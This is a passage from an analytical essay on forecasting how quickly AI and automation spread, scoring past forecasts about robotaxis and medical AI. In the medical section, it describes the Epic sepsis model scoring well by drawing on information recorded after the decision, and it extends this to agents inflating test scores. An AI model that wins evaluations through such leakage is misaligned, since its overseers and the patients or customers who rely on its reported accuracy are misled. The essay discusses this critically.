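Six cases are far fewer than the 20 to 30 that Flyvbjerg and Budzier want in a reference class, and they are not independent. All come from transport, three depend on the replacement of the same American cars, and stability control is an extension of antilock brakes. Albaum warns that a single case cannot establish a generalisation, and six related cases are only slightly better evidence. He acknowledges that he is not a neutral historian, having spent 18 years on the board of an insurers' institute that campaigned for airbags.

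All six also reached lasting general use, but Abeles describes two devices from the same dispute over crash protection that failed. American rules for 1974 cars provided for an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until people fastened their seat belts. Many owners disconnected the wires, and the House of Representatives soon voted by a large margin to end the requirement. Carmakers later installed automatic seat belts in millions of cars to satisfy the 1984 rule, but drivers disliked them so much that by 1991 the industry was planning to phase them out. Adding these devices gives a class of eight, two of which never reached lasting general use. Both failed because of how people reacted to them, and AI agents face the same risk.

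The start dates are also open to dispute. TravelUpdate's *Which airline made the world's first autoland in passenger service?* finds three airlines claiming to be first, one with a Trident in June 1965, one with a Boeing 727 that made a complete automatic landing in February 1967, and one with a Caravelle that landed in fog in January 1969. Each claim is correct under its own definition of the first autoland. For airbags, the law covered all new vehicles in 1998, which was 46 years after the patent application, 29 after the first proposed rule, 25 after the first cars with airbags went on sale, and 14 after continuous sales began. A forecaster could use the 46-year figure to support a slow forecast for agents or the 14-year figure to support a fast one, and the dates would be correct either way. She can guard against this by choosing the starting event before she looks up any dates and using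 the same event for every technology in the class.

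## Forecasts for autonomous vehicles and what happened

Driverless cars offer a rare test of forecasting by comparison because two forecasts used opposite reference classes. In 2017, RethinkX compared them to smartphones and digital cameras, and expected robotaxis to take over nearly all American car travel by 2030. Todd Litman compares them to airbags and automatic transmissions, and thinks autonomous cars will make up half of new cars in 2045 at the earliest. As of late 2026, robotaxis serve 15 American cities but account for fewer than one in 20,000 of the miles Americans travel, so supporters of either forecast can cite one of these figures as evidence.

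### Smartphones against airbags

In RethinkX's *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030*, Arbib and Seba (2017) predicted that fleets of electric robotaxis would provide 95% of US passenger miles (one person travelling one mile) within ten years of widespread regulatory approval. They expected that approval in 2021, or in 2019 or 2020 in some places. Ride-hailing firms would replace their drivers in the first three years, and the service would then spread to suburbs and small towns. Its share would level off at 95% because a fifth to a quarter of rural users would not switch.

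Arbib and Seba expected price to drive all this. They forecast that a robotaxi would be used at least ten times as much as a private car and last 500,000 miles, making a ride four to ten times cheaper per mile than buying a new car. To show how quickly people respond to such savings, they turned to consumer technology. In an appendix, they note that analysts dismissed the iPhone in 2007, and that the world had 2.6 billion smartphones ten years later. They also describe how digital cameras destroyed the film business and how streaming cut CD revenue by 84% in a decade. The telephone, they add, took 75 years to reach 50 million users, while the tablet computer took two. They put robotaxis in the same category as Google Maps, as products that are better, faster and cheaper than their rivals at launch.

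All of those products succeeded, and a faulty early version of any of them could do little harm. Litman objects that cars are different because a broken one can kill. The history of smartphones also could not show when cars would drive well enough for adoption to begin. Arbib and Seba assumed that this problem was nearly solved, and wrote that the autonomy of cars on the road would depend on "regulation, not technological capability". They based their adoption curve on smartphones, and in an endnote they supported its 2021 starting date with announcements by Ford, BMW, Toyota, Audi and Nissan.

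Litman starts from the vehicle features described in the previous section and assumes that Level 5 cars, which can drive themselves under all normal conditions, will go on sale in the late 2020s at a high price.

| Decade | Share of new cars | Share of all cars | Share of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020s | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2030s | 2–5% | 1–2% | 1–4% |
| 2040s | 20–40% | 10–20% | 10–30% |
| 2050s | 40–60% | 20–40% | 30–50% |
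| 2060s | 80–100% | 40–60% | 50–80% |

These ranges put the halfway point for new cars in the 2050s, so 2045 is the optimistic end of his forecast.

Litman's reference class is also flawed, because airbags spread only as people replaced their cars, while passengers can use a robotaxi without buying a car. Arbib and Seba had complained that mainstream analysts treated self-driving as a feature of private cars, like rustproofing, and their criticism was right. Robotaxis arrived as electric fleets that sold rides, first in cities. Litman does expect shared robotaxis to become widely available, perhaps by the 2030s, but he still bases his travel forecast on how earlier features spread through private cars.

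Arbib and Seba made their forecast in 2017, whereas Litman has been revising his since 2013, most recently in April 2026. His figure of zero for the 2020s is therefore partly an observation of years that had already passed.

### Promises and forecasts

A company that announces a launch date is also trying to attract investors and engineers, and it doesn't say how likely it is to meet the date. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's driverless-car project, told a TED audience in 2015 that his eldest son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. That was a goal, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a median forecast of 2019.

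| Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla: a car that drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| General Motors and Lyft: thousands of self-driving cars giving rides | Early 2018 | Missed |
| Ford, BMW, Toyota, Audi and Nissan: self-driving cars | 2021 | Missed |
| Tesla: a million robotaxis | 2020 | None that year |

The first three rows come from the endnote in which Arbib and Seba defended their own date. The last comes from *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021). Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has co-founded several robot companies, has scored his own predictions every January since 2019. He also kept a March 2017 list of 21 industry forecasts about driverless cars. By January 2021, 12 of the 21 dates had passed without the promised event, and none of the other nine forecasts had come true early.

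One question from the first section was by what factor developers miss their announced dates. The five carmakers gave themselves about five years from January 2017, and almost ten have now passed, so they have missed by a factor of at least two. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised the million robotaxis in April 2019, 20 months before the deadline. More than 90 months have passed since then, so he has missed by a factor of at least four and a half. Both figures will keep rising until the promised vehicles arrive. General Motors will never deliver its vehicles, because it has closed its robotaxi business. An average over only the promises that companies eventually kept would therefore understate the delay.

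Tesla now runs some cars without an employee on board. These cars had covered over a million miles by 3 September 2026, up from 380,000 in late July, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). The fleet is still small. *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) reports eight active cars in Austin over one week in September, and *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reports 34 cars in Houston in October.

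Even Waymo, the market leader, has a mixed record of meeting its own plans. In February 2026 it said that new funding would help it enter more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. By 30 October it had expanded from six metropolitan areas to 15 American cities, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). But it exceeded a lower target, its plan to double from five major cities to ten during 2026, according to *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

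### Rodney Brooks's dates

Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018 to counter what he considered hype. Most took the form "no earlier than".

| Event | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2022 (his 2026 table has 2021) | Happened by 2023 |
| The same in 10 major cities, over larger areas | 2025 | Happened in 2026 |
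| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | About 15 cities |
| Driverless taxis in one major city that stop wherever the passenger asks | 2032 | Arguably happened already |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Not yet |

Brooks's date for ten cities was very good, and much better than Paul Christiano's bet on 2023. A "no earlier than" date is easy to get right, though, because it can fail only if the event comes early. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2040" in every row would have been wrong about the first two, but a forecaster who is slightly too pessimistic can look as accurate as one who is far too optimistic about the following years. Brooks partly acknowledges this by marking some predictions as too optimistic when the event still hasn't happened years after the date.

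The row for 2032 depends on what counts as driverless. Waymo passengers in San Francisco can already travel between most addresses in the service area, though they may have to walk a short way to the car. Brooks replies that the industry promised cars that drove themselves, while Waymo relies on customer agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who send instructions when the software can't handle a situation, and gig workers who close doors that passengers left open. For the 50-city prediction, he agreed to count services with remote helpers because he expects to be right anyway. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, he would probably have to mark it as too pessimistic. A forecaster who judges her own predictions should write down such rules before she knows whether they help or hurt her record.

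Waymo's service counts as unsupervised operation even though its cars sometimes stop for remote assistance. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) uses data from California's regulator to count 161,824 such stops in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 for every 100 rides.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo is so far ahead of its American rivals that its figures are close to those for the whole industry. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts its fleet at about 4,000 cars. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) lists at least 3,800 by metropolitan area, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Seven of the 14 areas listed have roughly 100 cars or fewer each and together hold about a tenth of the fleet, so the number of cities makes the service look more evenly spread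 than it is.

For rides, the newest firm figure covers only California, where Waymo gave 1,528,823 in September, or about 357,000 a week. Herger's list implies about 2,150 cars in California and 1,650 elsewhere. If *b* is how busy a car elsewhere is compared with a Californian one, then:

national weekly rides = 357,000 × (1 + *b* × 1,650 / 2,150)

This gives about 630,000 if the other cars are just as busy (*b* = 1) and about 490,000 if they are half as busy. The company's national figure in February was 400,000.

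In late 2024, when Waymo was giving about 150,000 paid rides a week, the expert panel run by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues put robotaxis at 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips. If the total number of trips has not changed, 490,000 to 630,000 rides a week would be 0.9% to 1.1% of them, or slightly less if ride-hailing has grown.

These numbers allow an early check of the panel's forecasts for 2027. If the share grew from 0.27% at a constant percentage rate, it would be about 2.4% in late 2026 to reach the experts' median of 7%, 1.9% to reach the public's 5%, and 1.0% to reach the superforecasters' 2%. The actual share is almost exactly on the superforecasters' path. To reach the experts' median, it would have to grow about sevenfold in a year.

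Robotaxis' share of all travel is far smaller. Waymo's cars carried passengers about 17 million miles in California in the third quarter (4.08 million rides averaging 4.25 miles). Scaled up to the whole country and a full year, with 1 to 1.5 people in each car, that is roughly 100 to 180 million passenger miles. Arbib and Seba put the American total at 4 trillion in 2015, so robotaxis carry between 0.002% and 0.005% of it. Fraga (2026) reports in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that Waymo's cars have driven over 300 million miles since the company began, which is about as far as Americans travel in 40 minutes.

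| Measure | Late 2026 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 15 | Robotaxis have arrived, about as soon as Brooks allowed |
| Weekly rides | About 490,000 to 630,000 | Fast growth, from about 150,000 two years earlier |
| Fleet | About 4,000 cars | Far below the million promised for 2020 |
| Share of ride-hailing | About 1% | The panel's superforecasters were right, its experts too optimistic |
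| Share of passenger miles | Under 0.005% | Litman's zero holds, RethinkX's 95% is out of reach |

### Scoring RethinkX and Litman

The date of RethinkX's main forecast has not arrived, but some of its earlier dates have passed. Arbib and Seba expected sales of new combustion-engine cars to end by 2024 and car dealers to disappear with them. Libby's *From Prediction to Reality*, RethinkX's review eight years later, puts US passenger car sales in 2025 at about 16 million. Brooks puts the electric share of 2025 sales below 8.5%, so more than 14 million of those cars still burned fuel.

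Libby nevertheless treats the forecast as on track. He points out that no robotaxi service existed in 2017, that services began in large cities as predicted, and that ridership is growing exponentially. These points are correct and support the direction of the forecast. However, the review does not mention that approval was due in 2021, or compare the predicted 95% with any current share. RethinkX could still argue that "widespread approval" has yet to happen, so the ten years have not begun, but this would remove the forecast's date, which was its useful part.

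Arbib and Seba's model needs 26 million robotaxis by 2030. Starting from 4,000, the fleet would have to double about every four months until the end of that year. Stumpf cites a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo plans to reach 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. That would be a doubling every six months, still slower than the model requires.

Litman has been right so far, but so would anyone who predicted a tiny share. The 2030s will be a better test, because he expects autonomous cars to provide 1% to 4% of travel in that decade. To reach 1%, the share must grow 250-fold from 0.004%. That would take about five years if it tripled every year, as Waymo's rides did in 2025, and eight years if it doubled. At 50% a year, the growth rate in California between September 2025 and September 2026, it would take nearly 14. These rates put the 1% mark anywhere from 2031 to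 2040, so his range for the decade looks reasonable. His reasoning may still be wrong even if his forecast is right, because this calculation doesn't depend on how quickly people replace their cars.

### Why it took so long

Arbib and Seba expected regulators to be the obstacle. Brooks wrote in January 2021 that the obstacle had been the technology, because cars struggled with unusual situations and even with some fairly common features of city driving. Waymo's first public service without a driver on board, in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, still had remote overseers, and the company would not say whether each one watched more than one car. Waymo aimed for only 100 rides a week by the end of 2020.

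Cruise, owned by General Motors, was one of the industry's two leaders and the first company with a regular service in the centre of a major city. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then dragged her along the road. Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Cruise was not entirely open about the incident. Cruise suspended its service that autumn, and General Motors closed the business in December 2024.

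Cruise had been telling the public that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. One accident outweighed that claim for several reasons, the first being that the average came from the company's own reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator thinks the cars crash half as often as human drivers if the reports are complete, and 1.5 times as often if the company is hiding problems. If she is 95% sure the reports are complete, she expects 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1.5, or 55% of the human crash rate. If the company's conduct lowers her confidence to 50%, she expects the cars to crash as often as human drivers, even though the recorded miles are the same.

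The type of error mattered too. Most recorded collisions are minor, so a low average collision rate is weak evidence about rare, severe harm, and Cruise had driven too few miles to measure that harm directly. Its cars also shared software, so the whole fleet might repeat one robotaxi's mistake, whereas a human driver who drags someone is evidence about only that driver. The accident also followed months of complaints. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) mentions traffic jams, interference with emergency crews and injuries to bystanders.

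The same regulators let Waymo keep driving in the city, which suggests that they had lost trust in one company more than in the technology. A developer of hospital agents could face the same judgment, because a low error rate will persuade a hospital only while the hospital believes the developer reports every error.

The same *Los Angeles Times* article said the sceptics had been right, and quoted Brooks warning of a possible new "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest. Anyone judging the forecasts that January would have classed robotaxis as a disappointment, like the Segway, but Waymo's annual rides more than tripled the next year.

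### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Waymo tripled its rides to 15 million in 2025. Much of the growth came from adding cars to a service that already worked, in cities where it already had permission to operate. Alphabet had been funding the business all along, but the $16 billion funding round announced in February 2026 came too late to cause that growth. The round and a $5 billion loan in October paid for the wider expansion that followed. In August, California's regulator approved service across 18 counties, up from the five where Waymo had previously reported rides.

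Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and began to return to them at the end of July. Its weekly rides in California fell from a peak of 330,400 in April to about 288,000 in July and August, before rising to a record in September. Hubbard suspects that the freeway pause caused the dip. Collisions, which the regulator defines as any contact, however minor, fell from 291 in the second quarter to 201 in the third, or 6 per million miles.

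Waymo's growth may now be limited more by demand than by its number of cars. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the second. Some of that empty driving may be preparation for expansion, and demand in new cities looks healthy. Compton reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before the service opened there. But RethinkX's fast S-curve depended on rides becoming much cheaper than owning a car, and there is little sign of that yet. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo, along with other businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

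Paying people to help the cars is another cost that grows with the fleet. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions. The power cut made many cars need help at once, which would rarely happen if their problems were independent.

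On ordinary days the cars needed remote help 4.9 times per thousand miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. At that rate, a fleet of 20,000 would need help more than 16,000 times a day if each car drove as far as the Californian ones do now, compared with about 3,000 times a day today. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis make money. A firm that runs thousands of AI agents with a few people on call should check how often the agents need human help, and find out what happens when they all meet the same unfamiliar problem in one afternoon.

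## Forecasts for medical AI and what happened

AI has been used in medicine for longer than on the roads. In 1998, American regulators approved software that looks for breast cancer on X-rays, eleven years before Google began its driverless-car project. AI note-taking tools have since spread quickly through clinics, but systems that diagnose without a doctor are still rare. The best-known forecast about medical AI concerned radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans.

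### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to the podcast Data Skeptic, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. Many retellings leave out the ten-year figure. The ten-year deadline passed in the autumn of 2026.

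Gans, an economist who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton had the expertise to predict that software would read images better than doctors. But his advice also depended on what else radiologists do, who pays them and how many scans other doctors order.

The prediction came true for some individual diseases. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model that could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But like most radiology software since, it did only one task on one kind of image.

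General-purpose models can attempt any scan. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five of them on 50 difficult cases, and all did worse than trainee radiologists. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro soon scored 51% on the same cases, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for fully qualified radiologists. On a larger 2026 version of the test that also scored confidence, radiologists earned 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best of 16 models earned 758, according to The Decoder. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, so the gap may be much smaller on routine scans.

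If "completely obvious" means 95% and the event is AI beating radiologists at reading scans in general, Hinton's five-year forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, compared with 0.36 for Christiano's 60% forecast on robotaxis. Hinton's forecast would be correct if beating radiologists on any single disease were enough.

The advice has held up less well. Most of the figures below come from Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). The Mayo Clinic figures come from Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, and the figures for training places come from Works in Progress and from Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026).

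| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Practising US radiologists | Up about 10% in ten years |
| Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic | Up 55% from 2016 to 2025, to 400 |
| US training places | 1,208 in 2025, then a record; 1,241 in 2026 |
| Job advertisements | 4,333 in March 2026, taking 130 days on average to fill |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year |
| Caseload | Up 25% between 2018 and early 2025 |

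Training a radiologist takes five or six years, so if every programme had followed the advice and stopped admitting doctors in 2017, no new radiologists would have qualified from 2022 onwards. At roughly 1,000 trainees a year, the country would now have about 5,000 fewer radiologists, on top of the vacancies it already has.

Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together, and The Decoder quotes him saying that AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". Part of his prediction holds up under this narrower reading, but it no longer supports his advice to stop training radiologists.

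Greater efficiency has not reduced the need for radiologists, partly because reading scans is only some of their work. Works in Progress cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. Suppose AI had halved the reading time per case everywhere since 2018. Total work per case would have fallen to 82% of its old level, but with 25% more cases the overall workload would still have risen slightly (0.82 × 1.25 ≈ 1.03). This assumes that radiologists' other work grows in proportion to the number of cases. The study also counted teaching and surgical procedures as working time, so the share spent interpreting images is probably higher for radiologists who mainly read scans.

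Reading scans faster can also create more work. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the 2000s, one in Vancouver found that its radiologists became 98% more productive with CT scans. But imaging per insured patient in the US rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, because doctors ordered more scans when they could get results sooner.

Payment rules protect radiologists too. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says that AI could already replace many radiologists, a claim that AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes. Europe may have been first to allow a narrow form of what Hinton predicted, just before his ten years ran out. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*,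 writes that the company Vara won certification in September 2026 to report normal breast-screening exams in 32 countries without a radiologist's direct review.

### An eye test without a doctor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had much earlier let software diagnose an eye disease, diabetic retinopathy, without a doctor. The disease damages the retina and can cause blindness, often without early symptoms, so doctors advise people with diabetes to have regular eye exams. Many skip them. A system called IDx-DR uses photographs of the retina, which staff can take in an ordinary clinic, and either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year.

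*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The system detected 87.2% of those with more than mild diabetic retinopathy and correctly ruled it out in 90.7% of those without. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018.

These error rates would be alarming in a system that released drugs. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, IDx-DR would catch 87 of them, miss 13, and wrongly refer about 84 people without it. But a wrong referral leads to one visit to a specialist, who corrects the mistake. A missed patient can be caught at the next annual test, usually in time because the disease tends to progress slowly. This makes the task easier to hand over to software than most diagnoses.

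According to Works in Progress, clinics may use the software only on adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and the software must reject poor photographs. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, promises to compensate a clinic for damages from the software's mistakes if the clinic follows the rules. Few developers offer this, and malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses that no physician has reviewed.

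Permission came about a year after the trial, but autonomous retinal exams did not become widely used. American insurers had no dedicated billing code for them until 2021. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices*, searched about 11 billion insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 and found 15,097 for AI diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. About 30 million American adults have a diabetes diagnosis. If each needed one exam a year, all the claims found would equal about one in 2,000 of the exams needed in a single year.

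### Over a thousand devices, two in regular billing

Retinopathy software was one of the successes. Wu and colleagues found claims for only 16 kinds of AI procedure, and this was one of only two with more than 10,000 claims. The other, an assessment of coronary artery disease, had 67,306. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices already had more than 500 entries by then, and it reached about 1,250 in July 2025. According to Works in Progress, radiology accounts for roughly three quarters of such devices.

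Billing claims understate the use of medical AI. The database does not contain every American claim, and most AI devices have no billing code of their own, so a hospital that buys software to flag possible strokes may have nothing separate to bill. Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI, but that figure counts radiologists who try one tool the same as those who rely on several. Actual use lies between these two measures, and neither supports using the number of cleared devices as a measure of deployment.

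Some cleared tools also work worse outside the hospital where their developers built them. Works in Progress reports that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on other hospitals' data. Of the devices in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital. A radiologist described software that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

### Epic's sepsis alarm

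Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, built a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic's own results for the model looked good, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

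*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and at a typical alert setting the model missed 67% of them. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, or nearly 7,000, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis.

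One reason for the gap was that the model counted a doctor's order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Using the orders made the model more accurate on past records, but an alert that arrives after the order is useless to ward staff.

Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model changed with the timing of the scores they counted. The model's AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only scores from before patients met the definition of sepsis, and 0.53 with only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood test for infection. Epic has since revised the tool and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

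The same mistake could inflate an AI agent's test score. Suppose a developer tests a refund agent on old complaints, and the records include notes that staff wrote after deciding each case. The agent may score well by reading the decisions in those notes. A forecaster who sees a high score on past records should check whether everything in the records would have existed when the agent had to act.

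### Notes against diagnoses

AI note-taking tools, often called ambient scribes, listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's record of it. Tierney, Gayre and colleagues (2025) report in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* that in 63 weeks from October 2023, 7,260 doctors at the Permanente Medical Group in California used one in more than 2.5 million visits. That is over 160 times the number of retinopathy claims that Wu and colleagues found nationwide in more than five years.

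Surveys that ask the same people about AI for both documentation and diagnosis make a fairer comparison. In the American Medical Association's surveys, the share of doctors using AI for notes and billing records rose from 13% in 2023 to 21% in 2024, while the share using it to help with diagnosis rose from 11% to 12%. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 43 US health systems in late 2024. All were at least working on ambient notes, and 53% reported a high degree of success with AI for documentation. Although 90% had deployed imaging AI at least in part, Works in Progress puts the share reporting high success with radiology tools at only 19%.

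The cost of an error could explain the difference, but so could supervision. The doctor reads and signs the note, whereas nobody checks IDx-DR's result before the patient gets it. Two older tools, both supervised and both used where errors can kill, help to separate these explanations.

| Tool | Does a clinician check before acting? | Extra payment to the user | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient notes | Yes | None | Over 2.5 million visits in 63 weeks at one medical group |
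| Mammogram software | Yes | $7 per scan from Medicare | About 74% of US mammograms by 2010 |
| Epic's sepsis alarm | Yes | None | Hundreds of hospitals |
| Retinopathy software | No | A billing code from 2021 | 15,097 claims in more than five years |

Mammogram software spread because insurers paid for it, even though it was ineffective. Works in Progress recounts that the FDA approved it in 1998 and Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001. A study of 430,000 mammograms then found that clinics using it ordered 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

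The sepsis alarm shows that easy installation can help a tool spread even when its errors could be fatal. Hospitals that already ran Epic's records software could switch it on. Ambient note-taking tools are nearly as easy to install, needing little more than a phone and a link to the records system. Automatic eye tests are harder to adopt because a clinic has to buy a camera, train staff to use it and see enough people with diabetes to justify the cost.

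Payment and installation explain much of how fast supervised medical tools spread, while the harm an error could cause explains little. That harm matters more when a developer wants to remove the clinician. The FDA requires stronger evidence for autonomous diagnosis than for assistive tools, because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Insurers fear large claims for the same reason. Most ambient scribes need no FDA clearance, since they draft records and leave the diagnosis to the doctor.

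This explanation is tentative because retinopathy software is the only autonomous tool in the table, and it differs from the others in equipment as well as supervision. It spread slowly even though its errors are unusually easy to correct, so the harm from errors cannot fully explain how quickly tools spread. Time savings cannot fully explain it either. The Permanente doctors saved more than 15,000 hours in total, but little more than 20 seconds per visit.

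A clinician's check does not make a tool as safe as it seems, either. Works in Progress describes a 2004 trial in which specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group without prompts found 68%. The gap was widest when the software missed the cancer, apparently because the doctors took the lack of a prompt to mean the scan was clear. A hospital that stops supervising a tool because the supervisors rarely object may be relying on people who had stopped checking its output.

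### Utah lets AI prescribe

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let AI renew prescriptions. Patients of the startup Doctronic can pay $4 to renew any of about 190 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the scheme excludes painkillers, injectable drugs and drugs for ADHD, and that a human doctor must write the first prescription. The chatbot asks about the patient's medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor.

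Doctronic got permission to renew prescriptions in Utah without years of trials. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state officials waived the laws that would have prevented it, and that the FDA signalled it would not intervene. This fits the AI Futures Project's argument that the boldest adopters set the pace. Doctronic's main evidence before launch was its own comparison with human clinicians on 500 urgent care cases, in which it claimed that its treatment plans matched theirs 99.2% of the time, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. Treating urgent care patients is a different task from deciding whether a heart patient should stay on the same drug.

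Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that physicians' checks on the AI's prescription renewals loosen in stages. Physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything reaches a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then runs alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it.

About three months in, every request still needed a clinician's authorisation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents up to that point and no robust evidence of benefits. It also says outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit.

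According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic's data for January to September cover 2,317 requests, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. That is about a quarter, far less than a reader would expect from a headline about automatic prescriptions. With that total, at most nine groups of medicines could have passed 250 requests, and at most one could have passed the 1,250 needed for the system to run unsupervised.

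The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no harm to patients. But in 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. That is about 2% if the physicians reviewed 600 renewals, or 0.6% if they reviewed 2,317. The state is now having ten volunteer clinicians check the company's figures.

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter raising concerns about the pilot. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) and did not suspend the pilot.

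A more specific objection is that patients taking some of the listed drugs, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests. Researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic found no public evidence that the system receives the results. Closed-loop insulin pumps also adjust doses without a doctor's approval, but a sensor continuously measures the patient's blood sugar. A renewal based on an outdated blood test could do harm for weeks before anyone noticed.

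Responsibility for such harm is less clear than with IDx-DR. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and the state's agreement preserves patients' right to sue. But the company's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration, so patients may find it hard to sue.

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from the startup Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that prices start at $4.99 a month. The AI chooses from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

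Nolla's AI writes first prescriptions and needs a physician's advance approval for only its first 100 patients. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions, which looks easier, but it needs advance approval for the first 250 requests in each group. The difference makes sense if Utah set the checks by how much harm a mistake could do. An unsuitable acne cream usually irritates the skin, and the patient can stop using it, but the wrong heart drug can put someone in hospital.

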